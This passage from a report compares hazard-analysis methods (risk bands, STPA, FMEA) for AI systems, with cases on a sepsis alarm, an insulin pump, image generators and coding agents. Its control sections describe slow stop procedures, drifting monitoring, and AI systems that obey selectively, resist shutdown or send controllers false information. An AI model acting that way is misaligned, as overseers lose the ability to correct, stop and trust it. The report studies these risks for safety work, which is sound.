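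- **The model cannot do the job, but the factory relies on it anyway:** 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

The total is 6%, but the formula would give 2%. The formula leaves out accidents by a capable model and harm caused by a missing capability, which includes many incompetence-based hazards. The framework as a whole covers these cases, since its propagation operators include malfunction and misalignment, but an assessor might mistakenly use the example as a template for every scenario.

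The last term of the formula also combines every barrier between misuse and harm into one number. If the factory has both a code review and an emergency stop, a single figure of 0.1 doesn't show which one is preventing harm. The number of attempts matters too, as it did with the phishing emails, and the researchers tell assessors to allow for it.

### Broad bands and the highest score

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose from nine likelihood bands rather than give exact probabilities, which would suggest a precision that nobody has about unprecedented events. The bands run from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds below one in a trillion. Assessors also choose from six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9.

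Moderate errors matter less when estimates are given as broad bands. In the factory example, a band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would contain both the incomplete estimate of 2% and the fuller one of 6%. A tenfold error would be more likely to move the estimate into a different band.

The final report card gives the highest risk level that any scenario reached, both for each group of aspects and overall. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest estimate stands. Reporting the highest level stops a long list of trivial scenarios from diluting a serious one, but it does not show how the risks from separate scenarios add up. If a system has 100 independent ways to cause the same harm, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%, but the highest score reflects only the 1 in 1,000. A separate table in the workbook gives the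 number of scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could still notice the problem.

Because the score is a maximum, extra scenarios can raise it but never lower it, so a developer who searches thoroughly may report a worse result than one who stops early. The workbook records how deep each assessment went, which helps with comparisons, but one team can search harder than another at the same recorded depth. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors may not reproduce one another's results exactly. In their comparison of assessment methods, they give probabilistic risk assessment a low score for enforcing objectivity.

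### Chin's dimensions and flowcharts

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes a much smaller set of risks and draws one pathway for each. The six risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin first describes each risk along seven dimensions:

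| Dimension | Possible values | Gradual loss of control | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Capability or failure | Variable | Variable |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Several | Variable |
| Linearity | Linear or non-linear | Non-linear | Linear |
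| Reach | Harm stays with those involved, or spills over | Stays with those involved | Spills over |
| Order | Direct effect, or a consequence of another effect | Variable | Direct |

The values indicate which types of safeguard to consider. If a risk involves deliberate misuse, for example, a company can check who its customers are. Chin recommends systems-theoretic analysis over traditional techniques when a risk's causes interact non-linearly.

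Assigning the values takes a lot of judgement. For gradual loss of control, Chin rates competency and order as "variable" in the main text, as in the table above, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the paper's closing summary. Chin also classifies attacks with biological weapons as harm that stays with those involved, although the victims take no part in the attack. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

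Each pathway runs from a hazard to an event to a consequence. Chin's "hazard" is usually a model capability, which this report calls a risk source. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI systems that are good at many kinds of work, the event is that they displace human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. The flowchart shows the steps in between: businesses adopt the systems widely, people lose their jobs, and without wages they cannot pay for basic needs.

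Laying out these steps shows where safeguards can go. Few developers would agree to make a model worse at useful work, so Chin places most of the safeguards later in the sequence, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their incomes. For biological weapons, by contrast, there are safeguards at both ends of the sequence, from restricting a model's abilities to limiting the spread of an outbreak.

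Chin also gives a historical parallel for each risk. The parallel for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of US shares. The fall and recovery together took less than half an hour. The crash shows that years of slow automation can end in a sudden failure, but it doesn't support the steps about jobs and wages, which the flowchart depends on.

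An analyst who looked only at a model's capabilities would miss the environmental pathway. In this pathway, data centres use a lot of energy, which causes harm if the electricity comes from carbon-intensive sources. The emissions would be the same however capable the models were.

### Choosing pathways and knowing when to stop

The three methods leave different choices to the analyst:

| | Who chooses the pathways | How many result | When the search ends |
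|---|---|---|---|
| Codex analysis | The developer's team, across six areas | Not published | No published rule |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Assessors, guided by the taxonomy | No fixed number | When assessors can justify stopping, aspect by aspect |
| Chin | The author, from risks that the literature often discusses | Six | After one scenario for each risk |

Chin set the size of the search in advance, so it has a clear end point. This makes the flowcharts easy to explain and compare, but Chin acknowledges that other plausible scenarios remain for each risk. Wisakanto and colleagues search much further and set no comparable end point. They say the right amount of searching depends on the aspect, the context and the information available, and they require assessors to write down why they stopped. A reviewer can then challenge the decision, although two reasonable assessors could still stop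 at very different points.

### Too many scenarios to assess

One objection to forward tracing is that it produces more scenarios than anyone can assess. The taxonomy's 60 or so aspects can form roughly 1,800 pairs and 35,000 groups of three. At one hour per pair, the pairs alone would take one person about a year. Considering competence and incompetence separately, or applying any of the 26 operators, would add to that time. The developer would probably replace the model before the assessors finished.

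Wisakanto and colleagues agree that nobody can list every pathway. They treat the taxonomy as a guide to sampling across the full range of pathways. Assessors with little time can work through the ten groups without examining the individual aspects. Pairs are optional, and for larger combinations the researchers recommend using known or imagined threats instead of trying every possibility.

These shortcuts keep the work manageable, but each can discard a pathway that leads to harm. Bottleneck analysis changes one aspect at a time, so it can miss a harm that needs a modest improvement in two. Examining pairs would catch that harm, but it would bring back the large number of combinations that the shortcuts are meant to avoid.

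Assessors also use a first impression of severity to decide which pathways deserve attention. This makes sense when a harm is plainly enormous or trivial, but it works badly for small harms that build up over time, such as the biased diagnoses. Operators such as accrual are meant to find these harms, but an assessor may have dropped the pathway before applying any operators to it.

The strongest reason for dropping a pathway is evidence that the model cannot perform a necessary step. The Codex team relied on such evidence when it rated the weapons scenario improbable. One finding about large programs could settle many other scenarios that depended on them. But Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to bring out a capability does not prove that the model lacks it.

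Given this objection, no one can claim that a forward analysis is complete, and there is less reason to treat the highest score as a measure of a system's total risk. The objection matters less when the purpose is to choose barriers, because many pathways pass through the same few steps. For example, an operator who requires approval for outgoing messages does not need to list every way an attacker might plant an instruction.

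That also suggests that assessors can stop when new scenarios only rearrange steps already on the list. But a team whose members share a blind spot will reach that point too early. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the categories and examples in their own workbook could have this effect by drawing assessors towards familiar risks.

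## How does systems-theoretic analysis find hazards when no part has failed?

Analysts using systems-theoretic methods look for hazards in how the parts of a system control and inform one another. This lets them find hazards even when every part works as designed.

Thomas (2024), an engineer at MIT, gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer should switch off the thrusters after landing. During the descent, the legs unfold and vibrate, and the sensors send a touchdown signal. The computer switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air, and it crashes. The legs unfolded, the sensors detected a real movement, and the software followed its rule, so an engineer who tested each part separately would probably have passed all three.

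### Safety as a problem of control

In 2004 Nancy Leveson published STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that covers cases where no part has failed. Earlier approaches looked for human error, a broken component or a poor safety culture. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains that in STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system in a safe state when conditions were at their worst.

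The basic unit of the model is a loop. A *controller*, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, sends *control actions* to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about its state. The controller chooses its actions by applying a decision rule (the *control algorithm*) to its current picture of the process (the *process model*). A person's process model is what they believe about the situation. The spacecraft's computer had a sensible rule, to switch off the thrusters after landing, but its process model wrongly recorded that the craft had landed. According to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect.

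Control loops can be stacked in levels. A doctor controls an infant's treatment, a hospital sets rules for the doctor, and a regulator sets rules for the hospital. One diagram can therefore include software, staff and law, and an analyst can look for missing or misleading feedback at every level.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure for finding hazards with this model. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for its four steps. Rismani and colleagues followed the handbook to analyse the Dutch sepsis model, going through all four steps for each of data collection, model development and use on the ward. Use on the ward is the easiest to compare with the fault tree.

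### Step 1: losses, boundary and hazards

The analysis begins by identifying the harms people want to prevent, which STPA calls losses. Rismani and colleagues list five: loss of the infants' life or health, staff time, the reputation of doctors and the hospital, patients' privacy, and the quality of care and of the technology.

The analyst then draws a boundary around the parts of the system that its designers can at least partly control. Inside that boundary, the analyst looks for hazards, which are states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The researchers name three for the ward: a doctor may misunderstand the model's output, wrongly diagnose sepsis and prescribe antibiotics, or diagnose sepsis too late. A late diagnosis counts as a hazard even if many infants would recover anyway, because the analyst assumes the worst case instead of estimating the odds.

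These entries read more like a doctor's mistakes than states of a whole system. "An infected infant is on the ward without treatment" would fit the definition better and would not imply in advance that the doctor is at fault.

### Step 2: who controls whom

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. Rismani and colleagues drew two versions for the ward because the hospital could introduce the model in two ways.

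If the doctor is free to ignore the alarm, the alarm is feedback, and the doctor is at the top of the diagram with two control actions, ordering a blood test and treating the infant. If the hospital requires the doctor to follow the alarm, the warning system moves above the doctor and the alarm becomes a third control action. The software is the same in both versions and would get the same accuracy score, but in the second, a false alarm can lead to a needless test even if the doctor has good reason to doubt it.

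### Step 3: unsafe control actions

For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, may give it when it is unsafe, may give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or may continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions on the ward:

| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Given at the wrong time |
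|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders a blood test | No test when an infant needs one | Unnecessary test | Too early or too late |
| Doctor diagnoses and prescribes | Infected infant gets no treatment | Treatment based on a misreading of the risk | Too early or too late |
| Warning system raises an alarm | No alarm when risk is high | False alarm, or too many alarms | Alarm comes late |

A full entry has five parts: the controller, the control action, the type of error, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the warning system (controller) might give a high-risk alarm (action) too late (type of error) when an infant is developing sepsis (context), which leads to a late diagnosis (hazard).

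The table has no column for wrong duration, which applies only to actions that continue over time. A course of antibiotics that a doctor stops too soon would be an example, but the researchers' summary of the twelve actions doesn't mention one. Going through the four types prompts the analyst to consider such cases, but the analyst can still miss them.

### Step 4: loss scenarios and safety requirements

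The last step is to work out why a controller would act unsafely. The analyst follows the control loop, checking the feedback, the process model and the control algorithm.

In one of the published scenarios, a doctor treats an infected infant too late because the doctor has received no alarm and so assumes that the risk is low. With the event tree, the analyst had to think unaided of the possibility that the doctor would take the lack of an alarm as reassurance. STPA makes this problem harder to overlook because the analyst has to consider what the doctor believes and where that belief comes from.

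In another scenario, the warning system takes too little account of context and raises so many low-value alarms that doctors ignore them or switch them off. In a third, the alarms give no guidance on what to do next or fit badly into the ward's routine.

Analysts turn these scenarios into safety requirements, which are constraints that would prevent the unsafe action or limit its damage. Rismani and colleagues leave this stage out of their guideline, but a hospital could write its own requirements without making the model more accurate. It could require staff to examine every infant at set intervals, whether or not an alarm has sounded. The display could show when the model last received a usable signal, so that staff don't mistake a disconnected sensor for a sign that the infant is well. Someone could also track how many alarms doctors dismiss and report the figure to the developers.

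### What the fault tree left out

The fault tree for late treatment left out harm from unnecessary antibiotics because a fault tree has only one top event. It also had no way to represent an alarm that is correct but late, or a cycle in which false alarms make doctors less responsive.

The largest difference comes from the analysis of data collection. One hazard it identifies is that the training records contain features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. If doctors take extra measurements whenever they are worried about an infant, a model trained on those records could learn to detect the doctors' worry instead of the infection. It would score well on past cases but give no useful warning on the ward. The fault tree hides all of this in a single number, the model's miss rate, which might come from the same flawed records.

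Rismani and colleagues trace problems of this kind to a data team that did not consult doctors about which data to collect or how to process them. An analyst who already knew about the problem could add it to a fault tree, but one who has only a miss rate for the model may see no reason to look further.

### An insulin pump that learns

In the second case, a team in Canada is developing an artificial pancreas that doses insulin for people with diabetes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Clinical trials often exclude people who have other illnesses or belong to minority groups, so standard doses may suit them badly. The developers hope the program can fit the dose to each patient.

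In the analysis of the working device, the program sets the size and timing of each dose, the pump delivers it, and a glucose monitor sends back readings. The patient makes no decisions. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions, and almost all of them lead to too much or too little insulin. Several of the seven loss scenarios are ordinary faults, such as a damaged tube or a broken monitor, that any fault tree would include.

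Analysing the program's design reveals more. If its reward favours a quick drop in glucose, the program may learn doses that lower glucose quickly but harm the patient in the long run. It would then be working as its developers trained it to. If its simulated patients don't include the groups that clinical trials leave out, the program may also give poor doses to the people who most needed a dose tailored to them.

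The researchers also looked at the device in everyday care, where the problems involve people's judgement. A doctor might prescribe it to a patient it doesn't suit, or avoid it when it would help, and a family member might misread one of its alerts.

### Image generators for storyboards

In the third case, a filmmaker creates a storyboard for a client using a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Deaths are unlikely in this case. Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, then drew up a list of losses that included creativity, diversity, accessibility and reputation.

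The analysis found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the model with its safety filters, and nine in the filmmaker's use of the product. Many involve two teams at the company that makes the model. A responsible-AI team decides what the filters should block, and a product team builds them. In one scenario, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews and delivers its requirements late. The product team has a launch date to meet, so it uses filter settings from an earlier project. The filters then block harmless requests or let harmful pictures through, even though they work as the engineers set them.

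The researchers say the analysis also revealed hazards that, to their knowledge, nobody had recognised before. Their example is that filters based on English words could affect how language changes. They don't provide evidence that this happens, so it is best to treat it as a question for further study.

### Adapting STPA for AI

The three cases led to a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). It keeps the four steps but changes how analysts carry them out.

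Some changes deal with disagreement about what counts as harm. Nearly everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether a loss of creativity belongs in a safety analysis. PHASE directs analysts to consider three kinds of loss: traditional safety losses, poor performance, and sociotechnical harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Analysts consult the people affected and list no more than ten losses. They still have to decide whose values count, but readers can see which harms they left out and challenge the choice.

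Other changes deal with models that nobody can fully interpret. Developers choose the data and the filter settings but have little direct control over what a neural network learns. PHASE therefore puts the boundary around the processes of building and using a model rather than the model itself. For the image generator, "use of the product" was too vague a boundary, so the researchers narrowed it to making and publishing a particular storyboard, which the filmmaker can control by changing the prompt or choosing not to publish.

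PHASE also lets a component be a controller in one diagram and a controlled process in another, as with the sepsis alarm. It adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a model can do before anyone has adjusted the safeguards.

Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for the guideline:

- Analysts can find hazards that arise from the whole system.
- They have to consider social causes and social harms.
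- They can trace a harm back to the people who could have prevented it.
- They can update the analysis as the system changes.

The sepsis case supports the third claim well. If an infant gets the wrong diagnosis, the analyst can use the diagram to trace the error back to a gap in the data, a flaw in the training or a doctor's misunderstanding, and a different person is responsible for each. The fourth claim has less support because none of the three cases covers what happens when a system is updated.

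The evidence for all four benefits is limited because the lead author identified them by reflecting on analyses he or she had carried out. Experts and published research provided a check on the hazards, and graduate students tried out the guideline. But nobody has shown that PHASE prevented harm in a working system. The sepsis model was running in shadow mode, and the insulin program was still at the research stage.

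### A coding agent inside an AI company

More recent work applies STPA to systems that can take many actions without a person approving each one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI developer might use a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code, on its own software. The paper describes a generic company based on public documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

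The diagram has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The company's code is at the bottom. The engineer instructs the agent, and the agent changes the code. The engineer and the agent are controlled processes as well as controllers.

One loss is that people lose control over the company's code or internal infrastructure. One hazard that could lead to this loss is that the safeguards no longer match the model's actual abilities or degree of independence. The researchers reverse this hazard to get a safety constraint: the safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. If that constraint fails, a second one requires the company to detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

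The most closely discussed unsafe control action is a stop command that comes after the agent has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the safety team correctly decides to stop the agent, but the company's approval procedure takes too long. In another, a warning sits in a queue before anyone sees it. The stop command works in both cases, so the team would pass a test of whether it can shut down the agent, even though the process takes too long to prevent the harm.

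Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, to look for gaps in the safety policies that developers publish. They found a named controller with authority to expand a model's use, but none with authority to reduce it. The public documents also did not name anyone responsible for pausing or restricting a model, or for reporting incidents. Companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider can't check whether anyone holds them or would act in time.

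The researchers say they have not confirmed that any of these hazards occurs in practice, which would require access to a company's internal records.

### Other uses with language models

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a set of prompts for finding ways that people could lose control of an AI system. The paper distinguishes its work from Ayvali (2025), which it cites as a demonstration of STPA on AI systems.

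Their example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read the group chats of terrorism suspects and flag any plan for a bombing. Human controllers check samples of the messages and can change the agent's settings or withdraw it from use. The example includes all four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | What the controllers do |
|---|---|
| Not given | Leave an inadequate agent in use |
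| Given when unsafe | Make an unnecessary update that causes errors elsewhere |
| Wrong time | Withdraw an inadequate agent too late |
| Wrong duration | Withdraw the agent, then wrongly judge it safe and bring it back |

In one loss scenario, a controller adds a single keyword to the agent's instructions. This changes how the agent treats other messages, and the agent becomes worse at detecting threats overall. The controller's action is reasonable, but the controller is wrong about how the agent will respond.

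*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. The analysis treats the language model, the automatic checks, the step that releases a report and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards include two that a more accurate language model would not remove: an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

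Researchers have also adapted STPA for security, in a method called STPA-Sec. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, or SEI (2026), contrasts STPA-Sec with "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. SEI reports that red teams for generative AI have concentrated on the model instead of the whole system and have not connected their findings to real-world harm. STPA-Sec begins with the losses that the defenders want to prevent, so its findings are connected to harm from the start.

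### A long list with no likelihoods

STPA doesn't show how likely a hazard is. The three parts of the sepsis analysis list 33 unsafe control actions, with no ranking to help a hospital that can address only three. The links from these actions to losses help a little, since a threat to an infant's life matters more than a threat to a doctor's reputation. But most of the unsafe control actions for the ward can lead to loss of life, so the links don't narrow the list much.

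Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left the hazards they found unranked, because a ranking requires data on how often problems occur and how much damage they do, and AI developers don't publish it. In their view, estimates from public documents alone would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They suggest that people inside a company do the ranking, using its records of past incidents.

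This is a good reason for outsiders not to invent numbers, but insiders still have most of the decision to make. STPA can give them a list of candidates, but they need another method to choose from it. Leaving out likelihoods does have the advantage that nobody can drop a hazard at the start by guessing that it is rare.

### The cost of the work

For the image generator, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on the STPA for each of the three parts, or 30 to 36 hours in total, not counting the interviews and workshop. The researchers found 47 unsafe control actions. PHASE suggests that each one typically has two to five loss scenarios, which would give 94 to 235 scenarios to consider. The diagrams were simple, with no more than five controllers each. A company would need to repeat much of the work whenever it made an important change to the system.

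Supporters accept that the method is expensive, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes its cost, rather than its value, as the main constraint on its use. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal procedure for the last step, both to help new analysts who get stuck and to reveal gaps in a finished list of scenarios.

Another response is to give some of the work to language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy in tests on analyses by human engineers. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone and found weaknesses in both.

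The two results are compatible, because completing a defined task is easier than deciding what belongs in the diagram. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) accordingly proposes language-model support with human oversight. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest loss scenarios and another to group them, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. Using a language model saves time on writing the list, but someone still has to check the entries and look for missing ones.

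### What the diagram leaves out

The results also depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of their ward diagram for simplicity, although they expected both to be involved. If a nurse sees the alarm first and has to find a doctor, a delay in finding one could be as dangerous as a late alarm. The analysis has no control action or feedback to represent that delay.

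Carlucci and colleagues draw the system boundary around the AI company, so their analysis counts the theft of a model as a loss but leaves out the damage the thieves might do with it. They argue that covering both in one analysis would make it too diffuse to produce useful requirements. That may be right, but a company that stopped there would have only hints about the dangers to everyone else.

Both teams accept that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues reply that STPA makes the analysts' judgements open to inspection and was never meant to remove them. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. They also point out that when an analysis is divided, the parts share control actions and feedback at their boundaries, so an analyst can follow a hazard from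 one part to another. This helps with the gaps between the parts of the sepsis analysis, but it doesn't help with the nurse, because none of the parts includes the nurse.

A diagram can also go out of date while everyone follows the rules. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might gradually grant more exceptions to an agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything. Each decision may be sensible, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. The researchers found this pattern with a method that looks at variation in everyday work, because STPA models how a control structure is supposed to operate. PHASE's advice to revise the analysis after a change works for a new model or hospital policy, but less well for a slow drift that nobody recognises as a change.

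### When a system does not follow instructions

Rismani and colleagues define a control action as a constraint that a controller puts on a controlled process, so the arrow in the diagram suggests that the instruction has some effect. But two doctors who discuss a diagnosis influence each other without either being in charge, and Rismani and colleagues admit that control and feedback capture such human relationships poorly.

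An AI agent that works against its controllers is harder to analyse, but STPA does not assume that every instruction succeeds. Besides unsafe control actions, analysts look for safe ones that the controlled process carries out badly or not at all. Barrett and colleagues use this category to list ways an AI system might fail to comply. It might follow only the controls that suit its goals, resist being shut down, or send its controllers false information. It might also do what they want only because its own goals happen to require the same action. The feedback would then match that of an obedient system, so the controllers would have no warning before the goals diverged.

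Their list includes a case in which the system refuses an instruction because it recognises that obeying would break a safety constraint. An analyst therefore can't treat every refusal as a hazard, and has to work out what the instruction would have done.

A controller that has learned its behaviour from data is also hard to inspect. The spacecraft's engineers could read the rule for switching off the thrusters and correct it, but nobody can read the insulin program's dosing rule in the same way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of explicit procedures. PHASE avoids part of the problem by analysing the people and processes around the model, which are under someone's control.

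Rismani and colleagues argue that a control diagram is useful even for an agent that nobody can control, because it shows where control is missing. Barrett and colleagues are more cautious. They call it an open question whether their framework would apply to a system with general abilities at or above the human level, and note that there can be no evidence yet. For such a system, an analyst could write "the agent ignores the stop command" as a loss scenario. The corresponding requirement would be a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, but STPA gives no assurance that one exists.

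## Do these methods find hazards that other methods miss?

Supporters of STPA say that it finds hazards other methods miss. Some evidence supports this, and the best of it concerns hazards in which information is wrong, arrives late or never reaches the person who needs it. But the evidence comes from small studies and company reports, and the people who applied the method usually also judged the results.

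The most direct comparison on an AI product is with FMEA, the older method of listing how each part or step can fail.

### How FMEA ranks failures

An analyst doing an FMEA divides a system into functions, or a process into steps, and works out how each one could go wrong. For each of these *failure modes*, the analyst records the effect, the cause, and the control that would let someone notice the failure. The analyst then scores how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is to occur, and how hard the failure is to detect, each from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number* of up to 1,000, and the analyst deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

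*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies FMEA to the image generator that later became one of the PHASE cases. One step in preparing its training data is to filter out records that contain sensitive information. If nobody does this, the model might reproduce that information, so the severity is 10. The cause would be the lack of a requirement to filter, which scores 4 for occurrence. The development team checks for filtering before training starts, so the failure is easy to catch and scores 2 for detection. The risk priority number is 10 × 4 × 2 = 80.

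The same step has other failure modes:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive data removed | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Only some sensitive data removed | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Harmless data removed as well | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

The middle row shows FMEA at its best. A filter that partly works is more dangerous than a missing one because this failure is more likely and harder to notice. The last row is less convincing because it ranks the loss of harmless data, which mainly leaves the developers with too small a training set, above a complete failure to protect people's private information.

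A small change in one score can also change the ranking. If the analyst had given the first failure a 4 for detection instead of a 2, its number would have doubled to 160 and it would have moved up to second place. Multiplying the scores treats them as measured amounts, although they are an analyst's judgements on a ten-point scale. Still, FMEA produces a ranking, which STPA does not.

### Two methods on one image generator

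Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to the same three stages as in the PHASE case. They followed the standard procedures and didn't adapt them to look for social harms.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 22 | 22 | A filter lets some sensitive records through | One team sends its filtering requirements to another too late |
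| Model and filters | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter fails on Arabic written in Latin letters | Nobody updates the filter settings for the new product |
| Filmmaker's use | 11 | 9 | The artist can't write prompts in their native language | The client's requirements are too restrictive |
| **Total** | **47** | **47** | | |

The equal totals are a coincidence and don't show that the methods are equally good. The lead author chose how much each analysis covered. The FMEA covered three of the seven steps in the filmmaker's work, and the STPA of the training data covered four of six control actions. Covering more steps or control actions would have made either list longer.

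A method designed for hardware reliability found social harms without being modified. Of the 22 failure modes in the training data, 12 had clear social or ethical consequences, such as a model producing sexual images of real people without their consent. The other ten concerned image quality and how well pictures matched their descriptions.

The STPA and FMEA lists overlapped most on filters that remove too much or too little. Both also included the effect of English-word filters on newly coined words, which often come from marginalised groups. Because both methods found this hazard, it is not evidence that STPA finds hazards that FMEA misses.

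STPA did find problems in how people worked together. Besides the late requirements, it showed that the product team never saw the results from the filter that checks finished images, so the team could not use them to adjust the model. The FMEA of the training data listed only filtering steps and had nowhere to record communication between teams.

An FMEA could also have found that the teams might agree on the filtering requirements too late. If the analyst had listed that agreement as a step, they would next have asked how it could fail, and lateness is an obvious answer. The difference between the two methods may therefore come from what the analyst included at the start. This still favours STPA, because drawing a control diagram prompts the analyst to include the teams.

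The design of the study makes it hard to say more. The lead author led all six analyses, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Once someone has thought of a hazard while using one method, they can hardly avoid thinking of it while using the other. Four of the researchers had used the methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

There was also no comparison with people using neither method. Before the analyses, 15 artists attended workshops where a researcher showed them a list of known types of harm and asked them to imagine examples. The artists also described times when image generators had failed them. Both analyses used notes of what the artists said, so some of the 94 entries may have come from the artists. A third person who read the notes and listed what could go wrong, without using either method, might have produced many of the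 same entries.

The researchers checked the results against published work on image generators. This can confirm that a hazard is already known, but a hazard that doesn't appear there may be a real discovery or a mistake, and the comparison can't show which.

### What practitioners thought

In an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners whether they would want to use these methods. They interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

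The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten minutes. The order alternated between interviews so that neither method always had the advantage of coming first.

Participants liked the structure. Their existing reviews relied on brainstorming, on reading about similar products, and on tests that engineers designed from scratch for each project. Several found that FMEA resembled exercises they already did. With STPA, they valued starting from the people who might be harmed and looking at how a model fits into a larger decision-making process.

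They also questioned how either method would work for a model with no defined use, or with many, such as a large language model. An analyst can list the functions of a calorie-counting app but not those of a general-purpose model. Looking inside the model doesn't help, because what it has learned is spread across the whole network. One research scientist said that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore". Another said it is hard to score likelihood when nobody knows whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely, which is a particular problem for FMEA.

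The image-generator study avoided this difficulty by covering only one filmmaker and one storyboard. A company could likewise study only the most common or most dangerous uses of its system, but it would learn little about the others.

In the interviews, people with no expertise in safety engineering gave their opinions of a short description, and nobody carried out a full analysis. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Participants in the larger study were more hopeful, but said they would want concrete evidence of what STPA delivers before trying it.

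### Google's outages

Some of that evidence comes from Google, although it concerns ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot, reported by Falzone and Thomas in 2021, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and the report concluded that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

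This is stronger evidence than a list of possible hazards, because the incidents had happened despite Google's usual precautions. But the judgement was made with hindsight, and if the engineers already knew about the incidents, they would have known where to look. Thomas, one of the two people reporting the success, also co-wrote the method's standard guide, the *STPA Handbook*.

A later article by Google engineers, published by the computing association USENIX in December 2024, describes one failure in detail. A Google program monitors how much computing capacity each service uses and reduces the allowance of any service that consistently uses less than its share. A reduction is unsafe if the service needs the capacity.

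Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting allowances but had paid less attention to the measurements it relied on, which came from several data collectors and a complicated calculation. In 2021 those measurements were wrong for a critical service, and the program, working as designed, scheduled a large cut to the service's allowance. The program waited several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no notice of the pending change. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

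Google's usual approach was to trace how data moved between programs, set a reliability target for each one, and study past outages for patterns. None of these methods would easily reveal a missing message to a human. The article presents this as the kind of problem STPA can find, but doesn't say whether anyone had analysed the program before the outage.

According to the same article, Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with each analysis taking a matter of engineer-weeks. The engineers fixed problems before they led to outages, so nobody can know how many of those scenarios would otherwise have happened.

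Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that STPA has not spread easily there. Google began training staff in 2021 with a class of 40. When instructors used examples such as a crashed Mars lander, engineers replied that they couldn't see how it applied to software. About half the people registered for the first three-day workshop turned up, and most people who have attended the workshop have not gone on to try STPA on their own systems. Holthaus says beginners need guidance from someone experienced. That need makes Google's results harder to interpret, because a skilled engineer who spends weeks studying one system might find serious defects with any method or none.

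### From software to AI

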